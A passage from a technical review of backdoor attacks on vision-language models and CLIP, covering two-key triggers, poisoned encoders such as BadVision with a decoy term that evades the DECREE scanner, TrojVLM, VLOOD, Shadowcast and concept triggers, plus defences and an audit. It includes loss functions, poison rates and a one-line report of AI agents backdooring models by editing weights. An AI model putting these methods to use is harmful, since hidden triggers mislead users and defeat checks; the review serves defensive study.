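$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y\mid w\oplus q,\;v_1+u,\dots,v_{36}+u)\big],$$

where $w\oplus q$ is the question with the word added. The search adds $u$ to the detector's features instead of drawing a patch on the picture. A random patch often leaves no trace in those features, so the search would have no indication of how to improve it. At each step, TIJO also replaces the current word with the one in the vocabulary that should lower the loss most.

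If the lowest loss for any answer is close to zero, the model probably has a backdoor. The table gives AUC scores for telling backdoored TrojVQA models from clean ones.

| What TIJO searches | Word trigger only | Plain patch only | Both keys, plain patch | Both keys, optimised patch | All two-key models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Picture features | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
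| Both | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Neural Cleanse scored 0.50 on all two-key models. Adding the vector only to the top-scoring region, instead of all 36, reduced the joint search's score from 0.92 to 0.72. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US research programme that supported both studies, repeats the 0.92 score.

This score is probably higher than a user with one suspect model could expect. Sur and colleagues decided how low a loss is suspicious by training a classifier on other TrojVQA models they knew were clean or backdoored. Some clean models also had losses near zero, especially in three of the ten network types. The study didn't test an attacker who knows the method.

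### Two-key triggers in newer models

Newer models can also learn to require both triggers, but less reliably, and the text trigger alone often activates the backdoor. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported an early example in LLaMA language models adapted to process pictures. Their triggers were a red patch and the word "perhaps", and their training data included examples with only one trigger. In one model, raising the poison rate from 1% to 5% increased success with both triggers from 89% to 96% and reduced activation by the word alone from 22% to 6%. In some other settings, the word alone activated the backdoor more than 60% of the time, while the patch alone almost never did.

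*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is the most direct test of whether Walmer and colleagues' attack also works on vision-language assistants. It recreates the attack on LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL, each with seven billion parameters. The goal was to make the assistant answer as if every picture were the Mona Lisa. The poison rate was 1%, not counting the examples with only one of the two triggers.

| Assistant | One-key examples | Both keys | Word alone | Patch alone |
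|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 98.4% | 97.0% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 55.5% | 43.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 98.3% | 94.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 95.7% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL reproduces the 2021 result almost exactly, while LLaVA-1.5 largely fails to learn the combined rule. The benchmark's conclusion that text still dominates even with single-trigger examples is therefore too general. It doesn't hold for every attack on LLaVA-1.5 either, since another pair of triggers made that model add a fixed sentence to its answers 96.8% of the time when both were present and 0.2% of the time with the text trigger alone. Success also depends on the attacker's goal. Walmer and colleagues' attack worked only 25% to 34% of the time with both triggers when the aim was to make the assistants say "banana" instead of "car".

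Optimising the patch matters less in these assistants, which have no object detector to filter it out. With an ordinary noise patch and a different trigger word, Qwen2.5-VL still gave the Mona Lisa answers 84.7% of the time when both were present, and 8.8% of the time when only the word was.

Image-editing models, which take a picture and an instruction, show the same preference for text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, measured how much each trigger contributes. If $v$ is how much closer the edited picture is to the attacker's target than to the normal result, the interaction between the triggers is

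$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{text})-v(\text{image})+v(\text{neither}).$$

Suppose $v$ is 0.5 when the backdoor works and −0.5 when it doesn't. A true two-key backdoor then has $I=1$, and one that responds only to text has $I=0$. In all 18 experiments, $I$ was slightly negative, between −0.22 and −0.006, and the text trigger accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's effect. Some poisoned examples contained both triggers and others only one, but all of them had the attacker's chosen output, so nothing in the training data indicated that both triggers were necessary.

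An attacker can avoid the problem by using a contradiction between the image and the question as the trigger. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) does this with colours and objects, for example by asking about a green bus when the bus in the picture is red. Neither the question nor the picture is unusual by itself, so the model has to compare them. The attack succeeded almost every time on four types of model. But a user who gets a colour wrong might trigger it by accident, which two-key triggers were meant to prevent.

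Robot-control models that take pictures and spoken or written commands can also carry such triggers. In *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an object in the scene and a phrase in the instruction together made robots carry out an attacker's sequence of movements 58.4% of the time on average. Every poisoned demonstration contained both triggers, so this figure doesn't show that the robots needed both. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) used a trigger made of a faint image pattern and a false reading of the arm's position, and included training examples with only one of the two. On a cube-sorting task, the attack worked 79% of the time with both parts and never with an incomplete trigger. On a pick-and-place task, it worked 43% of the time with both parts and 46% with an incomplete trigger, so the model hadn't learned to require both.

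TIJO is harder to apply to current assistants than the attack is. It adds its vector to the regions an object detector finds and tries every answer on a fixed list, but current assistants usually have no object detector and write free text. *TrojanEdit* (2024) reports that TIJO also failed to detect backdoors in an image-editing model, whether it searched the text, the image or both.

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cues*, look for poisoned examples in the training data instead. They give the fine-tuned assistant each example in full, then without the picture, then without the text, and compare its predictions for the first five tokens of the answer. With a two-key trigger, removing either input should make the attacker's answer disappear. Ordinary questions about pictures also need both inputs, so the method measures how far each example departs from the pattern in known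 clean examples.

After this filtering, two-key attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% and 71.8% for two earlier filters. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant on other people's data could use this method, but someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter.

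## Backdoors in assistants that answer questions about images

The question-answering models of 2021 picked from a fixed list of answers, but current vision-language assistants write free text, so an attacker can target a wider range of outputs. A backdoor can add a sentence to an otherwise correct description or make the assistant describe a different picture.

### How an assistant is built

Most assistants have three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into a set of vectors, roughly one for each small area. A connecting layer converts these into vectors that the language model can process together with the question. The language model then writes the answer. In BLIP-2, an assistant from 2023, the connecting layer is a small transformer that condenses the picture into 32 vectors. LLaVA uses a simpler network.

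Developers rarely train all three parts together. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) points out that LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 keep their encoders frozen throughout training, because further training could make the encoders worse. BLIP-2 freezes both the encoder and the language model and trains only the connecting layer. When people later fine-tune an assistant, they usually change the connecting layer, the language model or both.

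A malicious supplier can therefore plant a backdoor in the encoder, and a developer who freezes the encoder will carry the backdoor into the finished assistant. An attacker can also corrupt the other parts during fine-tuning. Assistants without a separate encoder are open only to the fine-tuning attack.

### A poisoned encoder

BadEncoder only had to make a classifier assign a triggered picture to the attacker's chosen class. An assistant uses far more detail because it takes the encoder's internal features, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers, while CLIP's final embedding may have 512. Liu and Zhang designed their attack, BadVision, to make a triggered picture's internal features match those of one chosen picture, so that the assistant would describe the chosen picture's objects, colours and background.

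Poisoned captions don't give an attacker this much control. Liu and Zhang tried two such attacks on CLIP, including the one by Carlini and Terzis, and the similarity between triggered pictures and the chosen picture rose by only about 0.03 at most. (They didn't test whether an assistant built on such an encoder would at least mention the target class.)

The BadVision attacker needs a clean encoder $f$, the chosen picture $r$ and 5,000 unrelated pictures, but doesn't need to know which assistant will use the encoder. The first step leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a faint pattern $e$ that moves the features of any picture towards those of $r$. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The second step fixes the pattern and trains a copy of the encoder, $f'$, to minimise

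$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}(f'(x+e),f(r))\big]-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}(f'(x),f(x))\big]-\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}(f'(x+d),f(x+d))\big].$$

The first term strengthens the trigger's effect, and the second preserves the features of ordinary pictures. The third, which involves a decoy pattern $d$, is meant to defeat detectors.

When a photograph of a bus contained the trigger, LLaVA described it as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa, in a museum. MiniGPT-4, whose encoder had a different target, described a photograph of an office as showing a cat lying on a rug with a toy in its paw. Answers to follow-up questions also fit the false description. In one example, traffic had stopped at a red light, but LLaVA advised the driver to keep going because the tree-lined road looked safe.

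The attack succeeded on 100% of pictures from five datasets with LLaVA-1.5, and on 98% to 99% with MiniGPT-4. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches captions people wrote for the same photograph. For the clean encoder, "triggered" means that Liu and Zhang added a similar faint pattern without altering the encoder.

| Encoder | Caption score, plain | Caption score, triggered | Question accuracy, plain | Question accuracy, triggered | Triggered pictures described as the target |
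|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.2 | 86.6 | 78.5% | 78.6% | 21% |
| BadEncoder | 3.5 | 3.7 | 37.7% | 38.4% | 2% |
| BadVision | 86.6 | 1.6 | 78.4% | 35.1% | 100% |

BadEncoder damaged LLaVA so badly, even on images without the trigger, that nobody would have kept using the model. BadVision barely affected question answering on images without the trigger, although caption scores fell by about 5%. On images with the trigger, the assistant answered 35% of questions correctly, but this figure overstates how much it still understood, because more than a third of the questions had only two possible answers. It answered 15% of the open-ended questions about these images correctly.

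The first row suggests that the pattern has some effect even without a backdoor. On another dataset, of photographs taken by blind people, LLaVA described the target in 53% of cases when it used a clean encoder. Liu and Zhang nevertheless consider the pattern alone ineffective, because it hardly changed the benchmark scores. The two results are hard to reconcile, since false captions for a fifth of the pictures should have lowered the caption score by much more than 5%.

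One poisoned encoder can affect several assistants. Liu and Zhang put their poisoned encoder into the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 without further training, and the attack still succeeded every time. They also made a version of the attack meant only to stop the assistant from understanding pictures that contain the trigger. It took two hours to train and cut LLaVA's accuracy on one question-answering benchmark from 77.6% to 0.5%.

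### Passing an encoder scan

The DECREE scanner, which flags encoders that score below 0.1, missed both of the encoders altered with BadVision. The altered CLIP encoder scored 0.220, almost the same as a clean one (0.223), and MiniGPT-4's altered encoder scored 0.498. DECREE did flag both encoders when they were altered with BadEncoder instead.

BadVision can't spread out the triggered embeddings as DRUPE does without losing the details of the chosen picture, so it uses the decoy. During training, the attacker repeatedly searches for a pattern $d$ that gives all pictures similar embeddings, much as DECREE would, while keeping $d$ different from the real trigger. The third term then trains the encoder to respond to $d$ as a clean encoder does. Without that term, the score was 0.051 and the scan would have exposed the backdoor.

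This is strong evidence against relying on DECREE, but weaker evidence about other detectors, because the attacker had practiced evading the kind of search DECREE uses. Liu and Zhang tested no other detector.

Fine-tuning the encoder on 30,000 clean photographs left the attack's success rate at about 94%. The trigger is probably easier to remove than the backdoor. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that changes to a picture as it spreads online may destroy the faint trigger pattern, but they don't measure how often this happens.

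### Adding text to a correct answer: TrojVLM

The second route changes what the assistant writes. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained BLIP-2 to insert a chosen word, sentence or web address into its answer whenever a small patch appeared in the picture, while keeping the rest of the answer correct. The attacker controls the training data and process but changes only the connecting layer.

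To make a poisoned example, the attacker adds the patch to a photograph and inserts the target text at a random place in its correct caption. "A dog runs on the grass" might become "a dog runs banana on the grass". The insertions interrupt normal sentences, and a model trained in the ordinary way sometimes repeated the target text or produced nonsense such as "eating a spoon".

The usual loss for each word depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct word. TrojVLM adds a term that compares meanings. If $\hat e_i$ is the embedding that the model predicts for word $i$ and $e_i$ is the correct word's embedding, the loss for a text of $N$ words is

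$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log P(o_i\mid o_{<i},I,T)+\mathrm{sim}(\hat e_i,e_i)\Big],$$

where $I$ is the picture, $T$ the prompt and $o_{<i}$ the words before $o_i$. The added similarity gives the model partial credit for a word close in meaning to the right one, which should help it keep describing the picture.

The target text appeared in 97.5% to 99.7% of BLIP-2's answers to triggered pictures, across three captioning and two question-answering datasets. Lyu and colleagues also removed the target text and scored the rest of each answer. On one captioning dataset, the remaining captions for triggered pictures scored between 114 and 117, slightly above the clean model's 113.5.

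The added term matters less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Removing it lowered caption scores by 2 to 6 points and the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the performance on both measures.

BLIP-2 condenses each picture into 32 vectors, which probably explains why the target text and the description don't interfere with each other in the answer. In a photograph of a meal, attention maps showed that one vector covered the area with the patch while others covered the plates. When Lyu and colleagues set 99% of the image vectors to zero and kept only those with the patch, the target text still usually appeared. The language model can therefore take the target text from a few vectors and the description from the others.

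### Working without the original data: VLOOD

An attacker who downloads somebody else's assistant often can't get the data it was trained on. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces VLOOD, an attack for this case. It fine-tunes the assistant on 3,000 public image-text pairs and a poisoned copy of each.

Such a small and different dataset can easily damage the model or make the target text appear everywhere. VLOOD adds three things to ordinary training. First, it keeps a frozen copy of the clean model $F$ and penalises the altered model $F'$ for giving different word probabilities on plain pictures. Second, on triggered pictures, it penalises the distance $D$ between predicted and correct word embeddings. Third, it adjusts the balance $\lambda$ between the two groups as training goes on, in favour of whichever the model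 is handling worse. The total loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\big[L_{\text{clean}}+\mathrm{KL}(F\,\|\,F')\big]+\lambda\big[L_{\text{poisoned}}+D\big],$$

where KL measures the difference between the two models' probabilities. The table shows what each addition did on its own in BLIP-2.

| Training | Caption score, plain | Target text, plain | Caption score, triggered | Target text, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
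| Ordinary loss | 111.9 | 62.7% | 111.4 | 99.9% |
| With the clean model as a guide | 114.0 | 0% | 111.6 | 0% |
| With the embedding distance | 107.6 | 85.2% | 109.5 | 99.9% |
| With an adjustable balance | 104.0 | 0% | 109.7 | 99.9% |
| All three (VLOOD) | 115.0 | 0% | 110.7 | 99.9% |

Ordinary training planted the backdoor, but the backdoor also activated on pictures without the trigger. Imitating the clean model prevented the backdoor altogether, even though half of the examples were still poisoned. The adjustable balance restored the attack. The table gives little evidence that the embedding distance keeps triggered captions accurate, as intended, because ordinary training scored slightly higher on those captions than the full method.

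VLOOD succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on captions and about 98% on questions, but it was less well hidden in question answering. The score on images without the trigger fell from 66.1 to 60.9 on one dataset and from 45.0 to 39.4 on another. On the second dataset, the target text, "bad model with backdoor injection", also appeared in 2% of answers about these images, often enough that a user would soon notice something was wrong.

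The unfamiliar data was also fairly similar to the original. Lyu and colleagues trained on one collection of everyday photographs with short captions and tested on another. They didn't test a larger difference, such as using everyday photographs to backdoor a medical assistant.

In reported tests, two methods for filtering training data failed against VLOOD. One, Beatrix, found only 3.57% of the poisoned examples. Beatrix looks for a target class, which free text doesn't have. The result matters little for this attack, though, because the attacker trains the model and has no reason to filter the data.

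### Poisoned examples that look correct: Shadowcast

TrojVLM and VLOOD are attacks by a malicious supplier. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studied a data poisoner, who adds examples to somebody else's fine-tuning data. Anyone who read a TrojVLM example would notice the stray text, but the caption in a Shadowcast example correctly describes what a person sees in the picture.

Suppose the attacker wants an assistant to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. The attacker takes a photograph $x_d$ of Biden with a caption that names him, and a photograph $x_o$ of Trump. A search then finds a slightly altered version of the Biden photograph, $x_p$, that solves

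$$\min_{x_p}\ \|f(x_p)-f(x_o)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

People still see Biden in the altered photographs, but the encoder's features for them resemble those of Trump. During fine-tuning, the rest of the assistant learns to associate these features with Biden's name. Afterwards, it identifies Trump as Biden in unaltered photographs.

This attack uses no trigger, so it is targeted poisoning, though it affects a whole subject rather than one picture. Anyone who asks about the subject can get the false answer.

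Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image-text pairs mixed with poisoned pairs. With 50 poisoned pairs (1.4% of the data), the assistant identified Trump as Biden in more than 95% of new photographs. It mistook a car's engine warning light for the low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed.

The same method can change the opinions an assistant gives as well as the names. Two other sets of poisoned examples led the assistant to describe junk food as nutritious, and video games as good for physical health. A model trained only on clean data already gave the false video-game description for about half of the test pictures, so the video-game result should be compared with that baseline. GPT-3.5 classified whether these answers matched the attacker's message, and people agreed with its classifications 99% of the time.

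The attacker doesn't need access to the target assistant. Poisoned examples made with the encoders of InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 also worked on LLaVA-1.5 in most cases, although less well. Random cropping during training didn't stop the attack, and in three of the four tasks it survived JPEG compression of the training images. Xu and colleagues didn't test any defence designed for poisoning. Their clean dataset was also small, so their experiments don't show whether 50 poisoned examples would be enough among hundreds of thousands of clean ones.

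The attack depends on a link between two particular subjects. When Liu and Zhang used the method to make LLaVA describe any picture as a cat on a rug, it succeeded 3.4% of the time. The success rate rose to 86% when they crafted the examples from photographs of golden retrievers and tested the attack on photographs of the same breed.

### A concept as the trigger

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) still uses a trigger, but the trigger is something the picture shows rather than a change to its pixels. In the main attack, any clear photograph of a dog makes the assistant add a phrase the attacker chose to its description.

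A small classifier scores how strongly each training picture shows the concept. The attacker adds the phrase to the captions of the highest-scoring 1% of pictures, without changing the pictures. Fine-tuning then changes only the connecting layer. The table compares this attack with others on BLIP-2. The last column gives the caption score on ordinary pictures from COCO, the largest of the three datasets.

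| Trigger | Success, Flickr8k | Success, Flickr30k | Success, COCO | Caption score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 144.5 |
| White square | 70.9% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 138.8 |
| Faint overlay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 141.1 |
| Faint noise, adapted from Shadowcast | 83.7% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 139.2 |
| Noise in the corners | 93.0% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 139.5 |
| VLOOD | 99.9% | 100% | 99.4% | 135.8 |
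| A dog in the picture | 83.0% | 100% | 96.2% | 139.9 |

The concept attack is about as effective as the others, but its success rates are less precise because they are measured only on pictures that show the concept strongly, whereas a pixel trigger can be added to every test picture. Shen and colleagues give the example of a test set of 1,000 pictures in which 30 qualify. Even if the attack succeeded on all 30, its true success rate could be below 90%. The Shadowcast row does not test the original attack, which has no trigger.

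On LLaVA, the attack succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time but lowered the COCO caption score more, from 137.8 to 118.0. That is a larger drop than the phrase "moderate impact" in the paper's abstract suggests. The attack never succeeded on LLaVA unless the attacker gave the poisoned examples much more weight in the loss. Someone who can only poison the data can't set that weight, so the published results show what a malicious supplier could do. A data poisoner might compensate by adding more examples, since higher poison rates did increase success on BLIP-2.

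Filters for odd pixels miss this attack because its trigger is a concept, such as a dog, rather than a pixel pattern. Shen and colleagues passed the test pictures through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds a picture, losing unusual fine detail. All the pixel-based attacks collapsed, but the concept attack kept working because the dog was still recognizable. Detectors that compare a picture with its embedding should also fail, because the encoder is clean and represents the dog correctly. The false behaviour begins only in the connecting layer.

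However, ordinary users also set off the backdoor by accident. People would quickly notice a phrase that appeared with every clear photograph of a dog. An attacker could choose a rarer concept or a less conspicuous phrase, but when the phrase was a web address, the dog trigger's success rate on Flickr8k was only 50%. Success rates also varied for less concrete concepts, from 36% for "curved" to 100% for "yellow".

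A second attack by Shen and colleagues makes the assistant stop recognising a subject, so that it might call a cat a dog. During training, they attach a layer that represents the picture as a list of concepts, suppress the concepts most closely tied to "cat", and train the assistant to imitate the result. They then discard the layer. On COCO, 98.9% of captions that should have mentioned a cat no longer did. This figure includes any caption without the word "cat", so a caption that says "kitten" counts the same as one that says "dog".

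Shen and colleagues stress that the backdoor training data contains no cats. However, they didn't remove cats from the data used in the earlier stage, when the added layer learns its concepts. The attack therefore doesn't need poisoned examples of the target, but it hasn't been shown to work on a subject missing from all of the training data.

Planting a backdoor may also come to require less expertise. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) reported that AI agents had backdoored vision-language models by editing their weights, without any training.

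### Defences tested on assistants

In 2024, the VLOOD paper reported no known defence made for assistants that write free text. Several such defences appeared in 2026, and they act at different stages.

*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a defense that developers can apply during fine-tuning. It alters blocks of each training image and regulates how the model's outputs differ between versions of the image. It also limits the overconfidence in a single answer that a backdoor encourages. The method suppresses backdoors at low to moderate poison rates, so it offers less assurance against an attacker who controls a large share of the data.

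Someone who already has a suspect assistant can repair its connecting layer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* that backdoored connecting layers are much more sensitive to small disturbances than clean ones. Their method finds the most sensitive channels and resets them to the values they had before fine-tuning. Attack success rates fell to near zero, and the repaired models maintained their performance on ordinary tasks and ran no slower.

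This approach suits attacks such as TrojVLM, which change only the connecting layer. The user needs a trustworthy copy of the original layer. The repair doesn't change the encoder, so it probably won't remove a backdoor placed there, such as BadVision's.

The third option is to check images as they arrive. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how the language model divides its attention between the image and the text. If the ratio is unusual, the method treats the input as suspicious and drops the image vectors that attract the most attention. This worked much better than cleaning the pixels and needed no retraining. That may be because, as in the TrojVLM experiments, a few vectors carry the trigger and the rest are enough to describe the image. If the trigger is a concept such as a dog, dropping those vectors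 might also remove the dog from the answer.

None of these three methods addresses Shadowcast directly. Shadowcast causes false answers without a trigger, so there is no unusual input to detect, and its poisoned examples look correct to anyone who reviews the data.

### Which models researchers have tested

The evidence comes from fairly small, openly available assistants. Liu and Zhang used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and a 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4. Xu and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter models, and Shen and colleagues also used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. TrojVLM and VLOOD tested BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, all released in 2023.

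Size alone does not obviously protect a model. BadVision worked as well in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA as in the smaller one, which is expected because both use the same encoder. The evidence on fine-tuning attacks is mixed. An older attack that Liu and Zhang ran for comparison fell from 86% on the smaller model to 66% on the larger, while Shadowcast's results on golden retrievers rose from 86% to 88%. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, and these experiments don't cover assistants with hundreds of billions of parameters.

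## What each later use of a poisoned model inherits

Most studies test a backdoored CLIP model in the use the attack was designed for. Someone who downloads the model may use it for something else, such as searching a photo library or choosing the best of several generated pictures. In June 2026, Xiang and colleagues reproduced five attacks and tested each poisoned model in several uses. They found that an attack can succeed almost every time in one use and almost never in another.

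### Five attacks in several uses

All five models started from the same OpenAI release of CLIP, which uses the ViT-B/32 vision transformer, and most of the tests used CIFAR-10's ten classes. After poisoning a model, Xiang and colleagues kept its weights fixed and changed only how they used it. Besides classification, they tested retrieval (CLIP searches a collection of pictures for matches to a typed query), reranking (CLIP reorders a short list) and selection (CLIP picks one candidate from a small group).

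A combination was marked as not applicable if the trigger could not be fed into the system. For example, a classifier that receives only pictures can't respond to a trigger word. Counting such cases as zero would have made an attack look weak where it could not be tested.

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on frozen image embeddings | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (BadEncoder) | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
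| Carlini and Terzis | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Liang, Zhu and colleagues (BadCLIP) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| Yao and colleagues | 9.71% | Not applicable | 0.09% |
| Bai and colleagues | 9.73% | 100% | 0.10% |

In both classification columns, about 10% is what chance would give.

The low numbers for text search offer limited reassurance, because the tests may not have activated the attacks. Zero-shot classification and text search use the same similarity score, so the score can't explain the difference in results. But a classifier receives the attacker's picture, which can carry a patch, while a search engine receives a sentence. Xiang and colleagues don't make clear whether any picture in the searched collection carried the trigger. In a second search test, on COCO photographs, the first three attacks didn't change the results at all, as one would expect if nothing in the test activated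 them.

An attacker could upload a triggered picture to the collection instead. The poisoned image encoder would place it near captions about the target, so it should appear in searches for the target. The audit reports no such test.

Searches that start from a picture are clearly exposed. Liang, Jing and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models with CleanCLIP on two captioned datasets, COCO and SBU, then tested triggered queries. BadCLIP still returned the attacker's target first 58.9% of the time on COCO and 98.5% on SBU, while an ordinary patch did so less than 1% of the time. Bai and colleagues report a 98.3% success rate for triggered picture queries on Flickr30k when the search system uses their poisoned prompt network.

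### Swapping one encoder at a time

To find out which encoder carries a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues paired the poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder, and the poisoned text encoder with a clean image encoder. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with each combination. The last row shows results for their own attack on the text encoder.

| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
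|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100% |
| BadCLIP (Liang, Zhu and colleagues) | 9.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% | 99.94% |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| Text-encoder backdoor | 0.10% | 0.10% | 99.10% | 99.10% |

If $a_0$ is the success rate with both encoders clean, $a_I$ the rate with only the image encoder poisoned and $a_{IT}$ the rate with both poisoned, the image encoder's share of the effect is

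$$\frac{a_I-a_0}{a_{IT}-a_0}.$$

For BadCLIP, the image encoder's share is (99.93 − 9.92)/(99.94 − 9.92), or 0.9999. The same calculation gives the text encoder a share of 0.0002. Xiang and colleagues attribute a backdoor to one encoder if its share exceeds 0.7 and is at least 0.2 higher than the other's. They also require a total effect of at least five percentage points. Without that condition, the attack by Yao and colleagues would appear evenly split between the encoders, at 0.5 each, even though its total effect is only 0.04 points.

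BadEncoder's row was predictable, because the attack changes only the image encoder. The result for Carlini and Terzis's attack is more informative. The poisoned text encoder had almost no effect by itself, which supports their untested argument that varied captions push the change into the image encoder. The test is incomplete, because Xiang and colleagues altered an already trained model and didn't try repeating a single caption.

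### The caption attack that didn't reproduce

In Yao and colleagues' original experiments, a target picture came first in 92.7% of searches with the trigger word. In the audit's version, the target reached the top five in only 7.5% of searches. Xiang and colleagues tried eight settings, and the strongest reached 21.5%. That version also made the target 5 percentage points less likely to come first when CLIP reranked a list.

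The auditors conclude that poisoning captions doesn't give an attacker control of the text encoder, but their evidence is weak. The original test was already a search with a triggered sentence, so their 7.5% result mainly shows that they failed to reproduce the attack. Yao and colleagues trained CLIP on a million pairs, whereas the auditors modified a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million, which may be harder to redirect with a few false captions. The original result is the better guide for someone training a new model.

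### Whether the prompt backdoor reaches other classifiers

In the audit, Bai and colleagues' attack succeeded every time when the model used the poisoned prompt network and the picture contained the trigger. With only one of the two, it succeeded 10.0% of the time, about the same as with neither (10.2%).

Yet the audit also reports 100% success against classifiers that are trained on frozen image embeddings and don't use a prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the attack's design, which leaves OpenAI's image encoder unchanged. The trigger could still mislead a classifier built on those embeddings, as a carefully chosen pattern sometimes does with a clean network. But it had no effect on zero-shot classification with an ordinary prompt, and when Bai and colleagues plotted the embeddings of triggered pictures, the classes remained separate.

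The disagreement probably comes from labelling. Elsewhere in the audit, Xiang and colleagues call the attack's own test, which uses the prompt and trigger together, "downstream classification" and report a 100% success rate. They seem to have entered that number in the column for frozen image embeddings. If so, the backdoor affects only people who use the delivered prompt network. Training a linear probe on the unchanged encoder and adding the trigger to its test images would settle the question.

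### A backdoor in the text encoder

None of the five reproduced attacks gave the attacker control through the text encoder, so Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower, which does. The attacker is a malicious supplier who retrains only the text encoder. When a nonsense word precedes a description of a car, CLIP treats it as a description of an aeroplane.

One part of the loss compares three texts: the triggered car description $s^*$, the plain car description $s$ and the aeroplane description $t$. If $g'$ is the altered text encoder and $m$ a margin, it is

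$$\max\big(0,\;m+\mathrm{sim}(g'(s^*),g'(s))-\mathrm{sim}(g'(s^*),g'(t))\big).$$

This term reaches zero once the triggered description is closer to "aeroplane" than to "car" by at least the margin. Another term trains aeroplane pictures to match the triggered description. The remaining terms preserve ordinary classifications and text embeddings, and stop the trigger from matching every kind of picture or changing descriptions of other subjects.

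Xiang and colleagues then searched 5,000 COCO photographs with 200 queries about cars. When they added the trigger, the share of searches whose top result was an aeroplane rose by 52.5 percentage points. In one search, the highest-ranked aeroplane moved from 886th to first.

The attack also affected a system in which every other part was clean. An unaltered image generator produced 500 groups of six pictures, with one picture of the target in each group, and CLIP chose the best match for a query. With an ordinary query, the clean CLIP picked the target in 24.8% of groups. The backdoored CLIP, given the trigger, picked it in every group. The attack had almost no effect on classifiers that used only the image encoder, where its success rate was 0.17%.

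In the paper's headline measure, CLIP matched 99.1% of aeroplane photographs to the triggered car description. This alone doesn't show that the text encoder is responsible, because Xiang and colleagues got the same result when they retrained the image encoder instead, as a control. Reranking separated the two versions much better. The trigger raised the share of lists with the target first by 96.5 percentage points in the text-encoder version, but by only 21.5 in the control. Together with the encoder swap, this is good evidence for their explanation.

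*Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) planted backdoors in CLIP's text encoder to control an image generator, and warned that image search could be affected too. Xiang and colleagues later described text-encoder backdoors as missing from existing work, but this is true only of the five attacks they audited. The AMDET scanner, from 2025, looks for text-encoder backdoors.

The audit also covers only one CLIP architecture, and its encoder swaps rely mainly on CIFAR-10. The text-encoder attack always targeted aeroplanes, though it also worked with birds or cats as the starting class and with a second trigger word. The search results depend on the image collection, because CLIP can rank an aeroplane higher only if the collection contains one.

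### When a backdoor works without a probe

Carlini and Terzis did not explain why their backdoor sometimes misled zero-shot classification but not a linear probe on the same model. Liang, Jing and colleagues later measured much larger differences between the two on ImageNet, with "banana" as the target.

| Attack | Success, zero-shot | Success, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.00% | 0.19% |
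| Faint overlay | 99.62% | 0.01% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 1.38% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 76.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.43% |

One possible reason is that zero-shot classification compares a picture with captions, while a probe learns from photographs. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. Training on false captions could therefore move a triggered picture towards captions about the target without moving it towards photographs of the target.

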